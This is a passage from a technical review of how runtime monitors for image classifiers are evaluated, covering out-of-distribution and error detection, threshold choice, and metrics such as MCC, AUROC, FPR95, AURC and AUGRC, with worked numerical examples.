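The formula assumes that the test sets are independent, but these are not, because all 79 come from three image collections. A monitor that does badly on German signs in light snow will probably do badly on the same signs in heavy snow. Treating related sets as independent makes the critical difference too small. With only three independent sets, it would be 1.9, almost as large as 2, the biggest gap possible between three monitors. Because this error makes the test more likely to find differences, it can't explain why the test found none.

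Average ranks can hide differences that matter, though. If each of the three monitors were best on a third of the test sets, second on another third and last on the rest, all three would have an average rank of 2 and the diagram would show no difference between them. The choice should still matter a lot to an engineer worried about one particular threat. Ranks also ignore the size of a lead, so a monitor that beats another by 0.80 on snow and loses to it by 0.01 on noise has one win and one loss. The diagram supports the claim that none of the three is better overall, but an engineer still has to read the rows for the conditions the system will face.

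### Time and memory

A monitor has to finish before the system acts on the prediction. A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame, and the classifier uses some of that time. Ferreira and colleagues therefore also measured the time and memory that each monitor adds.

ALOOC runs two additional networks on each image, and the computation they need does not depend on the classifier. ODIN runs the classifier once, works backwards through it to find how to change each pixel, and then runs it again on the changed image. This takes very roughly three times as long as classification alone, whatever the size of the network. The box check makes only two comparisons per neuron, using activations that the classifier has already computed.

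Because LeNet is small, expressing overhead as a percentage of its running time would make the overhead of a separate monitor like ALOOC look much larger than it would with a modern network. A monitor that takes one millisecond doubles the time of a classifier that also takes one millisecond, but adds only 5% to one that takes 20. ODIN's percentage would stay about the same, but its overhead in milliseconds would grow with the classifier's running time.

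Once built, boxes need little memory. The last hidden layer of the original LeNet has 84 neurons, so one box for each of 43 classes takes 2 × 84 × 43 = 7,224 numbers, or about 29 kilobytes. But when Azeem and colleagues tried the box monitor on a CIFAR-10 network, it ran out of memory on machines with 190 gigabytes. The stored ranges can't account for that, so the cause was probably the way the software builds or tunes the boxes, a step that a car would not have to repeat.

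Tuning also takes time before deployment. Each experiment by Azeem and colleagues took between about two minutes and nearly five hours, and the longest was on CIFAR-10. A developer who retrains the classifier also has to refit any monitors that depend on it.

### Which images are the positives?

The way the rates vary from row to row suggests that some columns in the benchmark's tables count the ID images as positives, although the two-way scoring rule counts the OOD images as positives.

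Test sets built from the same dataset share the same ordinary images, and the monitor's threshold is fixed, so the monitor must reject the same share of ordinary images in every test, whether the other images show snow, noise or an attack. If OOD images are the positives, that share is the false positive rate, which should stay constant across shifts while the false negative rate changes. In some columns, however, the false negative rate stays constant instead.

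Judging by the pattern of the numbers, these columns most likely treat ID images as the positives, as the ODIN paper does. Precision can also be used to check this. A monitor that raises an alarm on every image has a precision equal to the share of positives, so its precision should match the share of OOD images in that test. If it matches the share of ID images, the column has swapped the two groups.

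A reader who misses the swap would mistake a lax monitor for a cautious one. The monitor in the invented example rejects 8.5% of the ID images and misses 30% of the shifted ones. With the labels exchanged, it would seem to reject 30% of the ID images and miss only 8.5% of the shifted ones. Its F1 would also look far better, as the earlier calculation showed.

The main finding still holds. Swapping both the true groups and the monitor's decisions leaves MCC unchanged. Swapping only one of them by mistake would flip the sign of MCC, so 0.61 would become −0.61, but values close to zero would stay close to zero. Anyone reusing the benchmark's numbers should trust the MCC column first, and work out the direction of the other columns before quoting them.

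### Thresholds and network size

A monitoring score can be useful even if its MCC at one threshold is near zero. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are one standard deviation apart. The AUROC is then 0.76, which is modest but far from chance. If the developer sets the threshold to accept 99.9% of familiar images, the monitor catches fewer than 2% of the unfamiliar ones. With equal numbers of each, its MCC is 0.09, which would look "nearly random" in a table of MCC values. With the threshold halfway between the two centres, the MCC is 0.38.

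MCC fell sharply on ordinary traffic signs, so the thresholds can't have been so strict that the monitors almost never raised an alarm. That would have left the system's score on ID data nearly unchanged. Instead, the monitors rejected many predictions, most of them correct. Better thresholds might have helped, but the developer would have needed some idea of the unfamiliar images to set them.

Network size is the other possible cause. Outside-the-Box and ODIN both depend on what the classifier has learned, and LeNet has learned much less than a modern network. The original LeNet has about 60,000 weights, whereas a ResNet-34 has about 21 million. If a network's features barely distinguish its own classes, they may not distinguish those classes from other inputs either. ALOOC doesn't use the classifier, so a larger network would not improve its OOD detection.

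Azeem and colleagues provide a useful comparison because they included boxes and ODIN among the monitors they tuned to detect CIFAR-10 pictures on a small digit classifier. The table gives the share of images that boxes, ODIN and the Gaussian monitor rejected. The MCC in brackets is calculated from those shares, assuming equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images.

| Images | Boxes | ODIN | Gaussian monitor |
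|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 9% | 17% | 29% |
| Digits with random noise | 9% (0.00) | 19% (0.03) | 29% (0.00) |
| Digits with more contrast | 8% (−0.02) | 18% (0.01) | 43% (0.15) |
| Digits after an attack | 16% (0.11) | 13% (−0.05) | 76% (0.47) |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 0% (−0.22) | 2% (−0.25) | 99% (0.73) |

Boxes and ODIN again scored near zero on the altered digits. On photographs of animals and vehicles they did worse than random monitors, because they rejected the photographs less often than they rejected real digits. So a different research group, using different software and data, got much the same result as the 2021 benchmark for two of its three monitors.

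The last column shows that a small network can't be the whole explanation. The Gaussian monitor also reads activations, and it detected almost every CIFAR-10 picture, but it also rejected 29% of ordinary digits. The activations therefore contained information for detecting these pictures that the boxes didn't use.

The ranking of monitors may also depend on what they are tuned to detect. When Azeem and colleagues tuned the monitors to detect Japanese characters instead, the boxes outperformed the other three monitors on noisy digits and on most of the altered digits. The 2021 benchmark avoided choosing a tuning goal by fixing thresholds without OOD data, so its results describe monitors not adapted to a known threat.

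### What stronger networks changed

Guérin and colleagues, whose group overlaps with that of Ferreira and colleagues, provide the best later comparison for the box monitors. On DenseNet and ResNet classifiers, a simple box monitor detected errors with a mean recall of 0.75 and a mean precision of 0.68. A random monitor's precision equals the share of predictions that are wrong, so 0.68 beats chance as long as fewer than 68% of the predictions were wrong. If half were wrong, these averages would correspond to an MCC of about 0.40, well above the typical value in the 2021 benchmark, but the monitor would still reject a large share of the correct predictions, about 35%.

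The boxes need no threshold, so their result is easier to compare with the earlier one. For the other five monitors, Guérin and colleagues used the threshold with the best F1. They therefore measured what each score could achieve with the right threshold, whereas Ferreira and colleagues measured what a developer would get without knowing the threat. Part of any improvement between the two studies comes from this choice of threshold and would disappear in deployment. Results also varied widely between scenarios, with a standard deviation of 0.19 for the boxes' recall.

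Even with a better network, boxes don't work well everywhere. In the runway experiments by Dario and colleagues, the alarms were clearly better than random on uncorrupted images but missed nearly all of the failures under the heaviest noise. Ferreira and colleagues would probably find this mix of decent and terrible results familiar.

Results for OOD detection on ImageNet are much further from chance. In the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, every threshold accepted 95% of familiar images. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, the best detector for each set would have an MCC of about 0.94 on plants, 0.79 on NINCO and 0.38 on the 655 mislabelled photographs in Fi-ImageNet-1k. A typical detector would do worse, but the general claim that monitors cannot beat chance at OOD detection no longer holds for classifiers of this quality.

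Those figures apply to novel classes. Detectors do worse in OpenOOD's full-spectrum tests, which also require them to accept shifted images of known classes. Zhang and colleagues found that data augmentation, which trains the classifier on altered copies of its images, improved OOD detection in both their standard and full-spectrum tests. A monitor's score therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the classifier, and the three methods in the 2021 benchmark might have done better on a LeNet trained differently.

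Later researchers have mostly scored alarms for only one of the two tasks. OpenOOD scores OOD detection, while *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* scores only error detection. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes four separate fields that work on detecting failures, each with its own metrics and baselines. It also argues that in most applications, we must allow for failures caused by changes that leave the label valid, as well as by novel classes. That supports the 2021 benchmark's broad choice of test images, even if its small network is a weakness.

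In *SENA*, Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the benchmark, present a monitor that compares an image's activations with representative ones recorded during training. Because an OOD image does not always lead to a wrong output, they designed the monitor to detect unreliable predictions on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

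## Scores without a threshold, and choosing the threshold

MCC and F1 measure a monitor's performance at one threshold, but most papers on detection report scores that cover all thresholds. A deployed monitor still needs one threshold, and the developer usually has to choose it without knowing what kinds of failure the system will encounter.

### AUROC, AUPR and the error rate at 95%

Suppose a higher monitoring score means a more suspicious prediction. As an evaluator lowers the threshold, the monitor rejects more predictions, and its recall and its false positive rate both rise from 0 to 1. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and the AUROC is the area under that curve. This area equals the probability described earlier, that a random unsafe case gets a more suspicious score than a random safe one, with ties counting as half:

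AUROC = P(unsafe score > safe score) + ½ × P(the two scores are equal)

For example, suppose three unsafe cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two safe cases score 0.5 and 0.2. Pairing each unsafe case with each safe case gives six pairs, and the unsafe case has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Only the order of the scores matters, and the share of unsafe cases in the test makes no difference.

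"Unsafe" can mean out-of-distribution or misclassified. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* gives the same formula for both and changes only the labels. An AUROC of 90% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cases the monitor was supposed to flag.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) uses precision instead of the false positive rate, so it depends on the share of positives in the test. A monitor that rejects at random has an AUPR equal to that share, which is 0.5 in a balanced test and 0.01 if one case in a hundred is positive.

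The third common score, FPR95, is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Its meaning depends on which class the paper treats as positive.

| Positive class | What the threshold does | What FPR95 measures |
|---|---|---|
| ID images | Accepts 95% of the ID images | Share of OOD images accepted |
| OOD images | Rejects 95% of the OOD images | Share of ID images rejected |

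Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that papers differ in whether they treat ID or OOD images as positive, and that some don't say. Rozumnyi and colleagues chose ID images, while Zhang and colleagues chose OOD images. The choice affects AUPR, but it doesn't affect AUROC as long as the evaluator also reverses the direction of the score.

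The convention also determines whether a developer could use the threshold in practice. A developer needs only ID images to set a threshold that accepts 95% of them, but a threshold that rejects 95% of the OOD images requires having those images in advance, and it changes with every OOD dataset.

### Equal AUROC, different miss rates

Two hypothetical monitors are meant to reject a classifier's errors. Monitor A scores 80% of the errors higher than any correct prediction and spreads the other errors evenly among the correct predictions. Monitor B scores 80% of the correct predictions lower than any error and spreads the other correct predictions evenly among the errors. If we pick one error and one correct prediction at random, then with either monitor the error is certain to score higher in 80% of cases and has an even chance of scoring higher in the rest. Both AUROCs are therefore 0.8 ×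 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Errors missed when it accepts 95% of correct predictions | 19% | 75% |
| Correct predictions rejected when it catches 95% of errors | 75% | 19% |
| AUPR with errors as positives, half of predictions wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| AUPR with correct predictions as positives, half wrong | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AUPR with errors as positives, 1% of predictions wrong | 0.81 | 0.05 |

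A car that brakes at every alarm can't tolerate many false ones, so it needs monitor A. Monitor B would suit a clinic where doctors have time to review a fifth of the images and must not miss an error. AUPR is higher for A or B depending on which class is treated as positive, so a reader who doesn't know which class that was can't use it to choose.

### Detection scores in 2025 and 2026

In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) compared their detector with eleven existing ones, following the OpenOOD protocol. Their method turns the accept-or-reject boxes of Henzinger and colleagues into a graded score, for example by counting how many monitored values fall outside the nearest box. The table gives AUROCs (in per cent), averaged over the near-OOD or far-OOD datasets, for the maximum softmax probability (MSP)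 and for the best detector in each column of their comparison.

| Familiar images | Classifier | Near-OOD, MSP | Near-OOD, best | Far-OOD, MSP | Far-OOD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 88.0 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 77.8 | 88.7 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 90.1 | 95.1 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 81.4 | 85.2 | 96.5 |
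| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ViT-B/16 | 73.5 | 82.3 | 86.0 | 92.8 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Swin-T | 76.8 | 83.0 | 86.3 | 93.2 |

Far-OOD detection has improved a lot on the 2016 baseline. With the ResNets, near-OOD detection has improved much less, by 1 to 5 points. The "best" columns somewhat overstate performance, because each entry comes from whichever method scored highest on the test, and that method changes from row to row. They also leave out methods that retrain the classifier, such as outlier exposure, which reached 94.8% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

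A detector's AUROC can fall sharply when the classifier changes. ASH, which modifies activations before the network computes its logits, had a far-OOD AUROC of 95.7% on ImageNet with the ResNet-50. With ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, it had 51.6%, which is close to chance, and with Swin-T it had 44.6%.

A detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise many false alarms. OpenOOD counts OOD images as positives, so its FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. ASH with the ResNet-50 rejected 19% of in-distribution images at that catch rate for far-OOD images, and 63% for near-OOD images.

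Larger pretrained networks have nearly solved some of the older tests. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) evaluates a Mahalanobis score on the activations of DINOv3, a family of vision transformers trained on a huge collection of unlabelled photographs. The average AUROC over nine pairs of datasets was 0.984 with the small version and 0.994 with the large one. On the hardest pair, AUROC rose from 0.864 with the small version to 0.970 with the large one.

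The 655 mislabelled photographs in Fi-ImageNet-1k are still hard for the biggest DINOv3 model. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers on them, again accepting 95% of the ordinary images. With the best detector for each classifier, the share of unfamiliar photographs accepted ranged from 64.4% for the seven-billion-weight DINOv3 to 80.2% for a ResNet-50. An average AUROC of 0.99 on easier pairs is therefore of little use to a developer who expects unfamiliar objects that closely resemble the known ones.

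### What the developer knows when setting the threshold

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN on a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the ordinary photographs, ODIN missed 50.9% of the house numbers. They then used CIFAR-100 as a validation set and chose the threshold at which the miss rate equalled the false alarm rate. With this threshold, ODIN missed 17.0% of the house numbers but rejected 19.6% of the ordinary photographs. The AUROC was 89.9% in both cases, because the scores had not changed.

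The standard way to choose a threshold is an exhaustive search. The developer computes the monitoring score for a set of labelled images, sorts the scores, tries a threshold at every position in the list and keeps the one that does best on some criterion. The chosen threshold depends on the criterion and on which images were used.

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues studied both choices using 24 monitors, whose task was to reject the classifier's errors. They used three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN), two networks for each dataset (a DenseNet and a ResNet) and four monitors for each network (the Mahalanobis score, activation boxes, the maximum softmax probability and the energy score).

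Each monitor was tested against nine threats: three datasets with novel classes, three covariate shifts (brightening, blur and pixelation) and three adversarial attacks. Each test targeted one threat, and the test set always contained half of the ordinary images and half of the target images. The tuning set had four versions, none of which shared any images with the test set.

| Tuning set | Ordinary images | Target threat | The eight other threats |
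|---|---|---|---|
| ID only | Yes | No | No |
| ID + target | Yes | Yes | No |
| ID + others | Yes | No | Yes |
| ID + target + others | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"ID only" represents a developer with no examples of any threat. "ID + target" represents a developer who has correctly identified the threat, perhaps through a safety analysis, and collected examples of it. "ID + others" tests the common-sense idea that tuning a monitor on many kinds of threat should prepare it for a new kind.

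### Why F1 sometimes rejected everything

Dang and colleagues first chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the tuning set. In 116 of the 864 runs (24 monitors, nine threats and four tuning sets), the resulting threshold was so low that the monitor rejected every test image.

They attribute this to class imbalance. Adding eight sets of threats to the ordinary images fills the tuning set with errors, and F1 ignores correctly accepted predictions. With 900 errors and 100 correct predictions, a monitor that rejects everything has an F1 of 0.947. A good threshold that catches 90% of the errors and accepts 80% of the correct predictions does slightly worse:

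F1 = 2 × 810 / (2 × 810 + 20 + 90) = 0.936

The search therefore selects a threshold that rejects everything. With 100 errors and 900 correct predictions, rejecting everything would score only 0.18, compared with 0.49 for the good threshold. So most of the 116 failures probably came from tuning sets with too many errors, although Dang and colleagues mention imbalance in both directions.

They tried two remedies. One was to duplicate examples from the smaller group before computing F1, which makes the groups more equal in size. The other was to replace F1 with the g-mean, the geometric mean of recall and specificity, where specificity is the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts:

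g-mean = √(recall × specificity)

A monitor that rejects everything has a specificity of zero, so its g-mean is zero. The good threshold scores √(0.9 × 0.8) = 0.85 however many errors the tuning set contains.

Across the 216 combinations of monitor and threat, F1 with duplicated examples gave higher recall with all four tuning sets, while the g-mean gave higher precision and specificity. F1 with duplicated examples therefore suits systems where a missed error is the greater danger, and the g-mean suits systems that have to stay available.

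### Knowing the threat helps, and unrelated threats don't

"ID + target" produced the best thresholds under both criteria. Adding the other eight threats to the tuning set made the results worse. Once those threats were included, also including the target made no significant difference. Dang and colleagues think the other threats dilute the target's influence on the threshold.

A developer who doesn't know the threat must choose between "ID only" and "ID + others". Using ordinary images alone worked better with the g-mean, while adding the other threats worked better with F1 and duplicated examples. Dang and colleagues therefore compared the better version of each, "ID only" tuned with the g-mean and "ID + others" tuned with F1. "ID only" had significantly better g-means on the test images (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰), but F1 did not differ significantly (p = 0.2).

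As expected, the monitors tuned for the g-mean had better g-means. More persuasively, the monitors tuned for F1 had no clear lead even in F1. At least for small images and classifiers of this type, these results support Dang and colleagues' recommendation to use ordinary images and the g-mean when the threat is unknown.

The threshold can move far, as in one example that uses the Mahalanobis score with a ResNet on CIFAR-10 to detect an attack named FGSM. The AUROC was 0.848 in every row.

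| Criterion | Tuning set | Errors missed | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with duplicated examples | ID only | 3% | 45% |
| F1 with duplicated examples | ID + target | 9% | 32% |
| F1 with duplicated examples | ID + others | 6% | 35% |
| g-mean | ID only | 9% | 32% |
| g-mean | ID + target | 12% | 29% |
| g-mean | ID + others | 39% | 16% |

In the last row, many of the other threats are shifted images that the classifier still labels correctly, although their activations look unusual. Rejecting them would lower the g-mean, so the chosen threshold is lax, and the monitor misses 39% of the errors on the test images. Dang and colleagues picked this example because the results differed so much between tuning sets, so a typical case would vary less.

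The g-mean also has a drawback, because it weights recall and specificity equally no matter how rare errors are. If only 1% of a deployed classifier's predictions were wrong, the g-mean threshold from the "ID only" row would raise about 35 false alarms for every wrong prediction it caught. The usual rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions scored worse on F1, g-mean and recall than tuning with the g-mean, but it keeps false alarms at a level the developer has chosen.

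Tuning the threshold on ordinary images also requires the classifier to get some of them wrong. Half of the CIFAR-10 test split is 5,000 images, and a classifier with 93% accuracy gets about 350 of those wrong. With 99.9% accuracy, a threshold chosen using the g-mean would be based on about five errors.

### Results tuned on the tested threat

Many evaluations split a set of unfamiliar images in two, tune on one half and test on the other. This "ID + target" condition overstates how well a monitor protects against unforeseen threats. Dang and colleagues point out that a developer with examples of a threat would usually add them to the classifier's training data, so the monitor would mainly have to deal with threats the developer has no examples of.

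The problem is worse when developers fit the monitoring score itself to examples of the threat. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the Mahalanobis method that learns from unfamiliar images how to combine several layers. On a ViT-B/16 trained on CIFAR-100, it detected photographs of places with an AUROC of 0.99 after fitting on other photographs from the same collection. After fitting on house numbers instead, its AUROC was 0.03, so it rated nearly all the places as less suspicious than ordinary images. With an older network, VGG16, its AUROC was 0.99 both times, so a method that works on one classifier may fail on another.

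Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, explain why testing on new images from the same collection doesn't expose the problem. A detector can learn to recognise a particular dataset, and this works equally well on the images used for fitting and those used for testing. When they left the whole test dataset out of the fitting data, the average AUROC of a linear detector fitted to the classifier's activations fell from 98.9% to 91.7% over 11 ImageNet networks and from 94.5% to 74.7% over six CIFAR-100 networks. On CIFAR-100, a simple score that wasn't fitted to any unfamiliar images did better than the fitted detector, reaching 80.8%.

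Lee and Kang chose a single constant in the scoring formula using OpenOOD's separate validation images and found no inflation in AUROC on either benchmark. This supports OpenOOD's practice for methods with one setting. It doesn't show that a rejection threshold chosen on those images would suit other threats, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

A stricter test sets one threshold on ordinary images and applies it unchanged to all other images. Capelli and colleagues did this for the same ViT-B/16, with a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct predictions on ordinary images. The table gives the share of each group that three monitors accepted. MACS, developed by Capelli and colleagues, compares activations in many layers with the usual pattern for the predicted class. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's output on an image with its output on filtered copies.

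| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | MACS | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, misclassified | 57% | 55% | 75% |
| Mildest corruption | 84% | 81% | 88% |
| Strongest corruption | 65% | 57% | 73% |
| House numbers | 34% | 34% | 20% |
| Photographs of places | 49% | 40% | 51% |
| Attack causing unsure errors (CW) | 30% | 30% | 16% |
| Attack causing confident errors (PGD) | 71% | 53% | 48% |

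The classifier labels some corrupted images correctly, so accepting a corrupted image is not always a mistake. In the other rows, every accepted prediction is wrong. All three monitors accepted more than half of the classifier's errors on ordinary images. This includes the maximum softmax probability, which had an AUROC of 0.90 for these errors.

### What AUROC can and can't decide

AUROC is still useful for comparing scoring methods. It measures how well a new score separates safe from unsafe cases, which a badly chosen threshold would obscure. Systems also differ in how many false alarms they can tolerate, so no single threshold would suit all of them. Risk-coverage curves, which plot the error rate among accepted predictions, also let the threshold vary.

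AUROC is a weaker guide to which monitor to install. It averages over thresholds that no real system would use, and the invented monitors A and B have equal averages but very different miss rates. Even an AUROC of 100% shows only that some threshold separates the test cases perfectly. If the safe and unsafe scores lie close together, a slightly different threshold could produce many errors.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a metric that takes this into account, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). They plot the false alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold and average the areas under the two curves, so a wide gap between safe and unsafe scores gives a better result. But AUTC requires scores between 0 and 1, and stretching part of that scale changes the result even though the stretched scores permit the same decisions. A comparison between two methods may therefore partly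 reflect how their inventors scaled the scores.

Their other recommendation, which is easier to defend, is to report error rates at one fixed threshold alongside any summary score. Evaluators should choose this threshold without using the test threats and keep it the same for all of them. For ODIN on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were 99% on Tiny ImageNet, 98% on a set of scene photographs and 90% on house numbers. At the threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, ODIN missed 4% of the Tiny ImageNet images, 11% of the scene photographs and 51% of the house numbers.

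## The error rate among accepted predictions

A car or a doctor acts only on the predictions that the monitor accepts, so the error rate among those is often the most useful figure to report. Researchers call this setting selective classification. At a given threshold, two numbers describe it:

coverage = accepted predictions / all predictions

selective risk = wrong accepted predictions / accepted predictions

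In the invented example, the monitor accepts 792 of 1,000 predictions and 60 of those are wrong, so coverage is 79.2% and selective risk is 7.6%. Without a monitor, coverage would be 100% and the error rate 16%, so the monitor roughly halves the error rate by rejecting about a fifth of the predictions.

The error rate differs greatly between the two groups of images. Among accepted ID images, 48 of 732 labels are wrong (6.6%), compared with 12 of 60 (20%) among accepted shifted images. A driver in fog who relied on the overall rate of 7.6% would encounter wrong labels more than twice as often as expected.

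Selective risk also means little without the coverage. If a monitor accepted only 20 of the 1,000 predictions and one of them was wrong, its selective risk would be 5%, but it would be useless because it rejected the other 980.

### The risk-coverage curve and the area under it

The risk-coverage curve shows every trade-off between selective risk and coverage. To draw it, an evaluator sorts the predictions from most to least confident and computes the selective risk of the first k predictions for each k. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, give an example for a CIFAR-100 classifier with softmax confidence as the score. Its selective risk is about 29% at full coverage and about 6% when it accepts the more confident half. A perfect score would rank every error below every correct prediction, so its curve would stay at zero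 up to about 71% coverage and then climb to about 29%.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all n cut-offs:

AURC = (1/n) × sum over k of [errors among the k most confident predictions / k]

A lower AURC is better. Papers often report it multiplied by 1,000, so a table entry of 14 means an average selective risk of 1.4%.

AURC mixes the classifier's accuracy with the monitor's ranking. If a classifier is wrong on a share r of the images, a random ranking has an AURC of about r, and the best possible ranking has

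best AURC ≈ r + (1 − r) × ln(1 − r)

For a classifier with an error rate of 16%, AURC ranges from 0.014 with a perfect monitor to 0.16 with a random one. For a classifier with an error rate of 5%, it ranges from 0.001 to 0.05. A random monitor on the second classifier would therefore get a lower, and so better, AURC than a fairly good monitor on the first.

Geifman and colleagues proposed the excess AURC to correct for this. It is the AURC minus the best possible AURC for the same classifier, so a perfect monitor scores zero whatever the classifier's accuracy. The correction is incomplete, so comparing monitors across classifiers still needs care. A random monitor's excess AURC is 0.146 on the classifier that is wrong 16% of the time and 0.049 on the one that is wrong 5% of the time, although it is equally useless on both. Excess AURC is safe for comparing monitors on the same classifier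 and images, because it then differs from AURC only by a constant.

### Why a score might include the classifier's accuracy

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* argues that it is an advantage for a score to combine the classifier's accuracy with the monitor's ranking of predictions. A score of the ranking alone can reward a method for making the classifier worse, because some monitors require changes to the classifier, such as a different training loss, that also change which errors it makes. Suppose one classifier makes 50 errors and its monitor catches 30. A second classifier makes 100 errors, many of them easy to detect, and its monitor catches 75. The second monitor has higher recall but lets 25 errors through, compared with 20 for the first.

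The paper's real example is ConfidNet, an extra network that learns to estimate the probability the classifier gave to the true class. Its developers had reported a better AUROC than a baseline that averages softmax probabilities over many runs, each with some activations randomly switched off. The paper confirmed that result, but the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and the baseline had the better (lower) AURC. Multiplied by 1,000, the baseline's AURC was 67.0 against ConfidNet's 72.7 on CIFAR-100, and 5.23 against 5.32 on CIFAR-10.

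The same paper introduced FD-Shifts, a benchmark that scores monitors by AURC on ordinary images, corrupted images, new kinds of known classes and entirely new classes. It covers six image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides. None of the published methods tested beat the softmax baselines across the whole range. The table gives some results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, with AURC multiplied by 1,000. The last two scores come from OOD detection.

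| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Largest logit | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| New kinds of known classes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| Novel classes: CIFAR-10 photographs | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| Novel classes: house numbers | 456 | 452 | 470 |

According to the paper, OOD methods had an advantage only on novel classes very different from the known ones. The results in the table are slightly more favorable, since both OOD methods beat softmax confidence on the CIFAR-10 photographs. On novel animals in the wildlife collection, however, the Mahalanobis score did much worse than softmax confidence (360 against 267, where lower is better). These results are for 2022 methods, and newer detectors have done better.

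The figures in the last two rows are high mainly because every prediction on a novel class is wrong, so they depend on how many novel-class images the test contains. FD-Shifts also removes misclassified ordinary images from its novel-class tests, to keep them focused on novelty. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but the result is not the error rate a user would experience.

### A few confident errors can decide the AURC

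Three of the four FD-Shifts researchers later co-wrote *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024), which criticizes AURC for giving far too much weight to the classifier's most confident errors. AURC treats one error among the ten most confident predictions as equally bad as 100 errors among 1,000 predictions, because the selective risk is 10% in both cases.

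In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) derived the exact weight of each error in the AURC. An error has weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions with lower confidence than that error. The table compares this with the weight in AUGRC, the replacement that Traub and colleagues propose, where an error has weight G.

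| Share of predictions less confident than the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 1.00 |

A very confident error is worse than a hesitant one because almost any threshold lets it through. But AURC counts one of the errors in the last two rows twice as heavily as the other, even though both get through at every threshold that accepts more than 1% of the predictions. The difference comes from stricter thresholds, which nobody would use.

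AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, replaces selective risk with generalized risk, which divides by all predictions instead of only the accepted ones:

generalized risk = wrong accepted predictions / all predictions

In the invented example this is 60/1,000, or 6%. AUGRC averages it over all coverages, so it is the average share of predictions that are wrong and get through. For a classifier with accuracy a and a large test set,

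AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

where the AUROC treats errors as the positives. The second term is what remains with a perfect ranking. With an accuracy of 84%, AUGRC runs from 1.3% for a perfect monitor to 8% for a random one. Improving either the accuracy or the ranking always improves it, which isn't true of AURC.

An invented test with 20 predictions, four of them wrong, shows the difference. Rank 1 is the most confident prediction.

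| Monitor | Ranks of the errors | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC | Errors among 12 accepted | Errors among 16 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 17, 18, 19, 20 | 1.00 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 13, 14, 15, 16 | 0.75 | 0.077 | 0.065 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 1, 18, 19, 20 | 0.75 | 0.195 | 0.065 | 1 | 1 |

Monitors C and D have the same AUROC, AUGRC and classifier accuracy, but D's AURC is two and a half times as high because of its one very confident error. A developer who needs 80% coverage should still prefer D, because at that coverage it accepts one error and C accepts four. Neither AURC nor AUGRC shows this difference. For a specific application, Traub and colleagues themselves recommend using the selective risk at the chosen threshold, which is also what a patient would want to know about an accepted diagnosis.

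The problem also occurs in real data. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared two systems and found that the one with both higher accuracy and better ranking had the worse AURC. Four very confident errors, out of that system's 446, caused the peaks in its curve up to about 27% coverage. Many of the most confident "errors" of both systems were ambiguous or mislabelled photographs, so a monitor can get a worse AURC because of mistakes in the dataset.

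This casts some doubt on the ConfidNet result for CIFAR-10. In a test of 10,000 images, a single error at the top of the ranking adds about 0.98 to the AURC (times 1,000), so one such error could account for the baseline's lead of 0.09. Its lead of 5.7 on CIFAR-100 is harder to explain this way.

Traub and colleagues reran the FD-Shifts comparison of 13 scores with AUGRC, and the top three changed on five of the six datasets. The rankings were stable when they resampled the test images, so the changes are probably not due to chance. The changes don't prove that the new rankings are right, but the case where the better system ranked lower is hard to defend.

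### Two scores with two thresholds

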